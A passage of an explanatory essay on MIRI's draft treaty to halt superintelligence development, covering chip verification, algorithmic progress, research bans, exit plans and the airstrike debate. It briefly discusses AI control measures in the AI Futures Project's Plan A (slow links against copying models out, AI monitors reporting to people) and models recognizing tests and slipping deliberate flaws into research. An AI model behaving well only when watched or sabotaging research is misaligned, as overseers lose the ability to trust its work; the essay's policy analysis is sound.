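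These methods work poorly below about 1,000 chips. Authorities would then depend on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and undercover operations against smugglers. They could also pay owners to move their chips into monitored buildings and let the owners keep using them remotely.

The schedule in the draft's appendix starts with the largest sites:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time for one such cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP |
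|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | About 1 day or less |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | About 12 days or less |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | About 117 days or less |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | About 2 years or less |

The main text is more demanding than this schedule, since it gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips. The schedule evidently allows for incomplete compliance by that deadline. A cluster of 90 chips could break the ban in about four months and still be within the time allowed for finding it.

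That would be a violation, but probably not yet a catastrophe. With present methods, 100 hidden chips would need about 160 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and 1,000 chips would need 16 years. Doing it in under two years would take about 10,000 chips, and the authors think intelligence services can probably already find a site of that size. So for now the main concern is large secret facilities, or many small ones working together.

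There may be enough chips for either. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government could probably trace many of them if it wanted to, but its rivals would still have to trust the result. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that many chips may be in military data centers that no state wants foreigners to enter.

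The paper argues that even a classified program probably bought its chips through channels that left records, and that any of its many employees might report it. It rejects the cheaper option of tracking only new chips because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A secret project needs only enough for one training run, and old chips could be enough even if they soon make up a small share of the world's computing power.

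### Following new chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is probably the strongest part of the scheme. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Scher speculated in his talk that about three factories make all the main processors. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new chip and track it to a monitored site.

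Under the draft, factories that inspectors cannot monitor have to stop making AI chips. Members of the agreement can normally buy chips from each other, with the technical body tracking each sale, but outsiders normally can't buy them. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, even among members, because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

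China's own chip industry is the main exception to this concentration. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a report on a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's Ascend chips. The report put the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. China's industry is therefore still well behind, and outsiders can at least estimate the size of such a site. But an agreement that relied only on TSMC and its suppliers would miss these chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

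### Telling training from use

Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to find out how they are being used. Running a finished model to answer questions, known as inference, would remain legal, but an inspector can't tell by looking at busy chips whether they are running a finished model or training a new one.

Inspectors could make a data center very inefficient for large training runs, while still letting it serve its customers, by slowing the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, engineers might divide the chips into groups of 64. Each group works on different data, and after every step the groups exchange the resulting adjustments to the model, which produces a lot of traffic. Answering users requires hardly any communication between groups.

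Inspectors could also check the operator's records of what the chips have done by repeating a small part of the work on other machines and comparing the results. Measurements of power use and heat would provide further evidence. Scher acknowledged that research on all of these methods is at an early stage and that it isn't clear which will work.

Ideally, chips would report their own activity, but a government that owns the chips could take them apart and try to defeat the reporting. Scher and colleagues expect that developing the necessary security will take another two to five years, and that retrofitting existing chips that inspectors already track will take one or two more. Until then, they want inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000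 seals in place.

Military and intelligence data centers would receive less intrusive inspections with more automated checks. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but it reduces scrutiny where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If inspectors can't confirm what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. This safeguard is dependable because verifying that a machine is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing. But it would be very expensive if the better methods failed and governments had to apply it widely.

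### Training spread over many small sites

The scheme assumes that large training runs need large clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, predicted that this would change. In its example, a developer who needs 100,000 chips divides them among twenty data centers. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily pay the difference.

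Rahman, who also works at MIRI, tested the idea against the draft's limit of 16 chips. He simulated training across many small sites with ordinary internet connections and found that a well-funded developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP without any single site passing the limit. Such a network would be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But nobody could find it from its size or power consumption, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help.

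His results are less certain for very large runs because the simulation relies on experiments with far smaller models and fewer sites. Costs also rise steeply as the number of sites grows. He still considers the basic finding robust. A methodical cheater would not need to match the largest companies to violate the agreement.

Rahman therefore wants to amend the draft so that a cluster also counts as large if it has more memory than 16 H100s. Each unregistered site could then hold only a smaller model, so the cheater would have to accept a worse result or operate about five times as many sites. More sites require more purchases and staff, which gives investigators more chances to find one and whistleblowers more to report. He also recommends a chip registry and short-notice inspections. He thinks these measures together would make secret networks detectable again, but he expects the registry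 and whistleblowers to be less effective against governments than against private groups.

Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require controlling all computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. This seems too strong while leading models still need thousands of specialized chips. It would become correct if ordinary computers were enough, and according to the review, large training runs could stop being physically visible within a decade.

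### When less computation is enough

Improvements in algorithms and data make this more likely every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If it falls by a factor of *r* every year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of *F* is

*t* = log *F* / log *r*

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take only 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). A developer could then train it without telling anyone. Training a model that matches Grok 4 would become legal, with approval, after about 5.7 years.

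The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to fall. If sixteen chips are acceptable now, the equivalent limit is about five chips after one year, two after two years, and a single H100 after two and a half. MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so after another one or two years the authorities would have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. This is their main reason for also restricting research on algorithms.

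Both calculations are very sensitive to the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly factor of about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two to six.

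Scher later argued that the real figure might be much higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he looked at how quickly later developers reach a level of ability that others have already achieved, which is the relevant question for a treaty. One method gave a factor of 60 a year and another gave 16. He settled on about 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A LessWrong commenter on the post thought the headline figure was too high.

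| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From Grok 4's scale to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 15.3 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The first row is Rahman's assumption, after corresponding with the people who drafted the agreement, about how fast software would still improve under it. If that assumption holds, even a fairly successful halt would have to lower its limits over time. The draft allows for this by letting the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change can last up to thirty days, after which it needs the approval of both governments.

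Some evidence also suggests that the usual estimates exaggerate the danger from small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The standard estimate implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, but at 10^16 FLOP the gain might have been only twentyfold. A run of 10^22 FLOP is a million times larger, so the twentyfold figure doesn't apply directly, but it does suggest that reducing the compute needed for an ability from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP could take longer than 4.2 years.

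The same work attributes most of the progress to a few design changes, especially the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Regulators might therefore see little change for several years, then find within months that their limits are far too high.

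### Computation after training

Limits on training also don't cover improvements in capability after training. Since about 2024, "reasoning" models have become more capable by doing more computation on each question. The draft assumes that existing models are safe to run, so it doesn't cap this computation.

Barnett replies that if dangerous results require a lot of such computation, only large clusters can produce them, and those are already monitored. This helps only if inspectors can recognize what is dangerous. They would have to distinguish permitted questions from forbidden ones, rather than training from inference. AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues aren't sure how thorough this screening is or whether it would work for more capable models.

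The most worrying use of existing models is AI research. If they can invent better algorithms, they can reduce the computation needed to train their successors without breaking any limit on training. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to make much difference. The draft's permission to run all existing models depends on that judgment. Because developers now rely heavily on AI in their own research, someone would have to reassess it before the agreement took effect.

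### Breakout time

The limits might hold for years and then fail quickly if a major power decided to ignore them. Breakout time is how long a state that abandons the agreement would need to build a superintelligence. Nobody can calculate it without knowing how much computation training a superintelligence would take, but the time needed for a large training run gives some idea. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours and match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 58 days. If a superintelligence took ten times as much computation as Grok 4, a million H100-equivalents would also need about 58 days.

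Other governments would have to notice the violation, agree on what it meant and respond within that time. They would have longer because the state would also need time to prepare the run and fix its failures, but it could do much of the preparation in secret before it expelled the inspectors.

The authors considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because existing AI is useful and because the right to keep using chips gives countries a reason to join. They rely instead on verification and on the willingness of other members to intervene. Keeping the chips in a few known places would also make them easier to disable.

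The November draft has some protections that the book's treaty lacks. Its Executive Council can cap yearly chip production so that no member accumulates a large surplus, and inspectors may use devices that switch chips off remotely. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters during that time, though a government that has decided to race would probably not comply.

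Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers, or make new chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licenses. These measures would lengthen breakout time more than a promise to give notice would, since they don't depend on the goodwill of the state that is leaving. But they need chips that resist tampering by their owner, and nobody has yet built chips secure enough.

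### The cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 still makes both statements, although Rahman had by then found that one of the plan's central limits needed an amendment.

Even a year's delay would weaken the ban, which starts slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the best of August 2025. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP one year later would achieve roughly what 3 × 10^24 FLOP did before, so a developer could train a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. If efficiency improves twentyfold, as Scher estimates, the same run would match one about the size of GPT-4's.

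Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but Barnett argues that some changes are nearly impossible to reverse. People won't forget a published algorithm. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, no one can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk, and developers routinely save many copies during training. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so the authorities would have to monitor small clusters worldwide.

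Barnett doesn't think anyone will be able to tell when a halt has become impossible, and so recommends some less demanding preparations now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking machines in a small number of countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Location reporting is the most urgent, because most chips already in use lack the necessary features. Every year without the requirement adds another generation of chips that inspectors would have to find by other means.

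## Restricting research and deciding when the halt ends

A limit on training runs weakens whenever someone finds a way to do more with less computation, so the draft agreement also bans some research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

### Why limits on chips are not enough

Steady gains in efficiency, perhaps threefold a year, would at least give regulators time to notice that their limits were becoming too high. A sudden advance like the transformer might not, and Scher and colleagues worry that another could come with little warning. Such an advance might, for example, make much better use of the computation a model does after training, which the draft does not cap.

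Someone might also build superintelligence using methods very different from today's, such as closely modeling the brain. Such a system would probably need far less computing power, in which case counting chips would not stop it. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than current AI does, as evidence that large reductions in computing power are possible. This suggests that better learning methods exist, but not that anyone is close to finding one.

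Research also needs fewer chips than large training runs do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had been developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. The sixteen chips that anyone may own without declaring them could perform that many operations in less than a day. Larger experiments would be harder to hide, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. Limits on chips would therefore slow this research but not stop it.

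### What the ban would cover

The draft restricts training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, and research that would undermine inspection, such as ways to spread a training run over many unmonitored sites. It also restricts better AI chips and better ways of making them, partly because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to conceal.

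An international Research Controls division would classify this work as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring, but governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The list of forbidden help is long because a company in one country might employ someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would be responsible for the part on its territory.

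Work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Article VIII of the treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* goes further, restricting any improvement in the capability or efficiency of leading models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. According to the book, a treaty that banned only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent a method that escaped the definition.

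The November draft restricts other kinds of AI only if they would materially advance toward superintelligence. This spares more harmless work, but officials must judge which ideas are dangerous before anyone has tested them. A method that helps a medical system learn from fewer scans might also help a general model learn from less text. Rahman's simulations of training across many small sites, which exposed a weakness in the draft, might have needed permission. Soon after publication, a member of the drafting team admitted that they did not yet have good answers about the details of this article.

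### Watching a small group of experts

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because few people know how to advance the most capable AI. They counted 2,708 names on the reports that accompanied six leading models, and estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of people are essential to the work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions more have some technical knowledge of AI.

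Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do closely related work. A researcher's own government could send an observer. Officials would also track where these people work and place auditors in organizations such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum, and Scher suggests paying whistleblowers as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

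Scher lists 28 possible measures and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. For known companies, he prefers software that scans their code and their requests to AI models and alerts a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious. Inspectors could also check every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still make a discovery on hidden chips, but inspectors would detect the group if it used the world's largest data centers to exploit that discovery.

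Most researchers would probably obey the law, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Researchers now take about four years to cut the computation needed for a given result a hundredfold. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same saving would take at least 42 years. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because a tenth as many researchers usually make more than a tenth as many discoveries. Rahman assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50 percent each year under the agreement, in which case the saving would take about 11 years.

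The small number of experts will also matter less as AI systems take over the research. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. If AI assistance made the remaining one-tenth of researchers ten times as productive, research would proceed as fast as it did before the ban.

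Governments could respond by allowing chips to run only approved models. People would object less to this than to surveillance of scientists, but nobody can yet show reliably that a given model can't do AI research. The research ban is therefore likely to work much better if it begins before research is automated.

### Nuclear and chemical precedents

The closest precedent for banning an idea is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovers it. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. The government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published a paper in September 2025 on the lawsuits that similar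 rules for AI could face, including free-speech claims under the First Amendment.

The nuclear law also had a different purpose, which was to keep American methods secret while the United States continued to build weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the American programs that captured German nuclear scientists and recruited German rocket engineers after the Second World War, but those programs took knowledge from a rival to use it. These examples show that a state can control dangerous research, but they don't show that it will give up its own.

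The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it prohibits the same weapons for every member. Its inspectors may interview staff, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected member cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power. The draft's version is weaker because its Executive Council must approve such an inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory.

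Violations would also be harder to detect than they were for earlier weapons. A nuclear program needs uranium or plutonium, whereas research on algorithms may need only a few chips. Even though nuclear programs are easier to detect, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which withdrew, from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. A halt on superintelligence would need a better record because, in its proponents' view, a single failure could kill everyone.

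Some precedents rely less on punishment. In 1994 several governments founded the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their skills. Something similar could help AI researchers who lose their jobs. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists voluntarily agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, but they did not have to give up the main aim of their field.

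### Whether the ban invites authoritarian rule

Governments would have to monitor a group of scientists and punish those who pursue forbidden ideas. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that countries could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher accepts that bad actors could misuse the enforcement methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

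The authors reply that a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control unrivaled economic and military power, and nobody could remove them. A halt would give countries time to create institutions that could prevent this. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They propose limiting the new powers through narrow laws, transparency and oversight by several countries.

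This reply is persuasive to someone who expects a small group to succeed at alignment soon, because no research inspector would have nearly as much power as that group. It is much less persuasive to someone who expects many companies and countries to have similar AI, or who thinks superintelligence is a long way off. That person would see the halt as creating new state powers immediately to prevent a concentration of power that might never occur.

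The reply also leaves a gap in the safeguards. Foreign inspectors would have strong reason to look for research that a government had secretly allowed, but little reason to look for a critic it had jailed on a false charge of doing such research. The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations of the halt or other activities that could cause human extinction, but it is unclear whether this would cover someone who reported abuse of the powers used to enforce the halt. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve search warrants, which would help if the judge could also refuse them when a government's motive was political.

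A successful research ban could reduce surveillance overall, because watching several thousand specialists is less intrusive than monitoring everyone's home computers. But if AI training became more efficient despite the ban, governments would be under pressure to do both, and that pressure would grow each year the halt continued.

### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment research should have become a strong field that has been solving problems for years, and experts should agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence. There should be strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Governments might also want to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power first. Development could then resume in a cautious project under worldwide monitoring.

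The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and nobody can tell in advance how difficult alignment will be. They therefore want an agreement that can last for decades if necessary, but that leaders can end sooner if research goes well. A critic who shares many of their concerns complained that the draft doesn't clearly distinguish a halt that must last for decades from one that might.

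According to MIRI's summary of the draft, members would review the agreement every three years. Any fundamental change would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. If the United States decided it was safe to continue AI development and China disagreed, the restrictions would stay in place unless the United States withdrew. This would prevent one impatient government from ending the halt on its own, but it could also tempt that government to leave.

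It would be hard to know when researchers had met the conditions. They could build a long record of success on existing models, but Yudkowsky expects methods that work on weak systems to fail on one that can kill everyone. Experiments on more capable systems would provide better evidence but would be more dangerous. MIRI's leaders acknowledged in January 2024 that regulators might struggle to recognize when development had become safe.

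### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to find ways of making people smarter during the halt, and then have the enhanced people work on alignment rather than leave it to people of present intelligence. One route is genetic, and another is uploading, as in Arbital's example of the fifty simulated researchers.

Soares thinks this would also make the officials' job easier. To approve a superintelligence, they would have to judge technical arguments they might not understand. Checking whether a treatment has made people better at solving problems is much simpler, and a mistake would be less likely to kill everyone. Enhanced researchers could provide some of the benefits people hope to get from aligned AI without anyone having to build it first.

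Many critics think this would take too long. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a shorter slowdown. One of its authors considered raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, so that the average person would score as high as roughly the top one in 740 people does today. He thought this would take at least forty years even if everything went quickly, because most parents would want to see how the first enhanced children turned out. He considered it very unlikely even within sixty years.

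Yudkowsky and Soares's plan may not need such a large change, since a few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough, but even that would be slow. In the same discussion, a researcher who had once proposed raising adult intelligence by gene editing wrote that his proposal had been far too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs. He thought genetic changes made before birth were quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. The first children would then need twenty or twenty-five years to grow up and train, so their work on alignment might begin in the late 2060s.

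Enhancement might also fail to make the world safer. The *AI 2040* author pointed out that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already unusually intelligent, and worried that enhanced people might race faster. Unsafe brain implants could also make some users slightly insane while they worked on AI at home. A defender of enhancement replied that people 45 IQ points less intelligent than us would probably never have noticed the danger from superintelligence, so smarter people would likely notice things we miss. The defender also expected most enhanced people to want to stop the few who raced.

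This is a reasonable argument for expecting better judgment on average, but the average may matter less than the most reckless group. A large increase in intelligence would give everyone, including that group, more options. Enhancement would therefore still require a working halt.

Uploads raise a more extreme version of the problem. An uploaded person running at high speed could live through millions of subjective years, become far more powerful than everyone else and destroy humanity by accident, even with good intentions. One supporter suggested uploading many people with different values and increasing their abilities slowly, so that none could overpower the others. The supporter also doubted that anyone who considers an uploaded mind too dangerous could hope to align an artificial one. An uploaded person at least starts with human values, and Yudkowsky considers giving a machine those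 values the hardest part of alignment. But uploading may be many decades away, and the halt would have to last for most of that time without it.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

A much faster alternative is to have AI systems do the research. OpenAI created a team for this purpose and later disbanded it. Anthropic's alignment researchers have the same goal. If AI could do decades of alignment research in a few years, the halt could be much shorter.

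The AI Futures Project put this idea at the center of Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, which it published in July 2026. Its authors want the transition to take ["maybe a decade or so"](placeholder)

, as opposed to a single year, in the words of Thomas Larsen, whom Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted.

<!-- Editor: the quotation just above carries a stray link target, "(placeholder)"; delete the brackets and the target and keep the quoted words. -->

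According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the project, the United States and China would first move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both could audit. In the early 2030s they would begin to raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They would stop in the mid-2030s, when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and have enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment. If that work succeeded, superintelligence might follow around 2040.

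The plan does not assume that these AIs are trustworthy. They would work in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AIs would watch everything they did and report suspicious behavior to people. The plan would stop at AIs at the level of human experts because these measures would not hold a superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a halt of a few months would be far too short, and that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. But he found it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years. They would do the equivalent of 100 billion years of human thinking every year, although many of their experiments would not run a hundred times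 faster.

Scher and colleagues agree that the approach might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to help might not be good enough to solve the hard problems quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would also need to either align these AIs beforehand or get honest work out of unaligned ones. Yudkowsky and Ngo had a similar disagreement about whether an AI can be good enough at research to save the world but still too weak to destroy it.

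Developments in 2026 support both sides. AI companies were making progress toward automating their own research, and Scher expected AI to take over more of the work from humans within several years. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation was the end of 2028. This makes it more likely that AI will be able to do a great deal of alignment research. But Scher also reported that models were getting better at recognizing tests, and that evaluators lacked methods to account for this. An AI that behaves well only when it suspects a test could produce research that looks sound but contains a deliberate flaw. Progress in automation is therefore much better evidence that AI can do alignment research than that people can trust the results.

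### The dispute over an exit plan

Supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. They argue that the halt delays the discoveries needed to end it, because it stops the development of more capable AI that alignment researchers could study and use as assistants. One supporter thought the benefit of a halt shouldn't be measured only in years, because a year with capable AI assistants and plenty of computing power might be worth far more than a year without them.

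Defenders of the agreement reply that it creates an international body which can change the rules once somebody makes a convincing case for safety. Researchers who needed a larger experiment could ask that body for permission. The defenders think future officials should settle the details because they will know more. They also doubt that Plan A sets a more definite end to its pause, since, as Rodriguez and Cox note, it allows the pause at expert-level AI to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

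Both replies are fair, but the plans still differ. MIRI's agreement would permit such experiments only as exceptions, whereas Plan A is designed to produce the systems they need. The plans also take opposite approaches to sharing knowledge. Plan A would require developers to publish their training methods, so that outsiders could check them and nobody could profit much from a secret discovery. One critic objected that this would spread a dangerous breakthrough around the world. An author of *AI 2040* answered that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant added that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it secretly.

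Plan A calls for hurry mainly because it does not expect a halt to last. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Plan A also assumes that each side might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, which could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Stopping all progress in chips and algorithms for longer than that might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent.

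Some readers favored destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which MIRI's authors had decided against. These readers argued that rebuilding the industry would take years, leaving time to revive a failed agreement. One *AI 2040* author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much larger advantage if nobody else had any. The defender of destroying the chips replied that such a project would also have no robot factories or large data centers to take over. The AI Futures Project includes a full shutdown in its scenario as Plan S, which the same author said might even be better than Plan A.

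Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose an agreement has a fixed chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse restarts a race with a 60 percent risk of catastrophe. A ten-year slowdown, which relies on AI to solve alignment, has either a 15 or a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if the agreement lasts all ten years. If a thirty-year halt lasts, the risk is 2 percent. The table gives the total risk.

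| Plan | 1% yearly chance of collapse | 3% yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, 15% final risk | 19% | 27% |
| Ten years, 30% final risk | 33% | 38% |
| Thirty years, 2% final risk | 17% | 37% |

If the agreement is durable, the long halt is safer whether or not the AI researchers are fairly trustworthy. If the agreement is fragile, the shorter plan is clearly better when the researchers are fairly trustworthy, and the two plans are about equal when they are not. Kokotajlo himself puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

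The table treats every collapse as equally dangerous, but a collapse under Plan A would leave rivals with far more computing power than they had at the start, so they could race faster than if they had never made a deal. Plan A therefore calls for each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centers if the agreement fails. MIRI's halt would need less of this protection, because it permits only modest growth in the number of chips and is meant to prevent algorithms from improving.

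## Force against violators: the dispute over striking data centers

A halt would still need some way to deal with a government that ignored it. In two sentences of his TIME article, Yudkowsky supported using airstrikes and accepting some risk of nuclear war.

### The two sentences

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if a country outside the agreement is building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to declare in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI matters more to them than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

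The sentences are connected because the country with the data center might have nuclear weapons. If the allies would never strike a nuclear power, any nuclear power could ignore the moratorium. Yudkowsky wanted them to decide in advance to strike anyway and accept the chance of retaliation. But he didn't say in the article who might start the nuclear exchange, and some readers thought he meant the allies.

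### How people read them

According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that continued AI research, but he had not written this. On 31 March, two days after the article appeared, he explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The headline is closer to what he wrote, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war.

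Vice also raised an objection that does not depend on the misreading. If the United States or China bombed a data center in the other's territory, the two would be at war. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and Vice argued that it would not show restraint after an attack on Texas. Vice considered nuclear weapons a real danger and superintelligence a hypothetical one, so it saw no sense in risking nuclear war to prevent superintelligence.

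At the White House press briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the article's warning but not its proposals for enforcement. He quoted the line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. When Doocy asked whether the warning was crazy, she replied that the government had a comprehensive process for AI. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* adds that the National Security Council had still not commented more than a day later. Neither that report nor Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023) mentioned airstrikes.

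Readers argued about the strikes at much greater length on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reported sending the article to four friends outside the field. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would kill everyone but still wanted to slow development drastically, because experts took the danger seriously. Another favored safeguards but found the article overwrought.

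Several members of the forum feared that the article would alienate people who might have supported milder measures. One member called the plan reasonable for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe above 99 percent and "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 percent. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what treating AI like nuclear weapons would mean.

Much of this argument treated several separate questions as one. Someone might accept force by governments but not by private citizens, or against a state that has broken its own promise but not against one that never made any. Someone might also support a threat of force while hoping nobody carries it out.

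### Private violence

Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied on 30 March that every law is backed by force, since the state jails people who defy the law and may shoot those who try to escape. He said an effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought writers should admit these harms so that readers can decide whether a policy justifies them. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and did not endorse shooting officials even when they enforce bad laws.

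He returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argued that lawful force, when it works well, is predictable and avoidable, because people who know the rules can obey them and be left alone. He wanted Altman to face the same law against building superintelligence as everyone else, and to have no other violence to fear.

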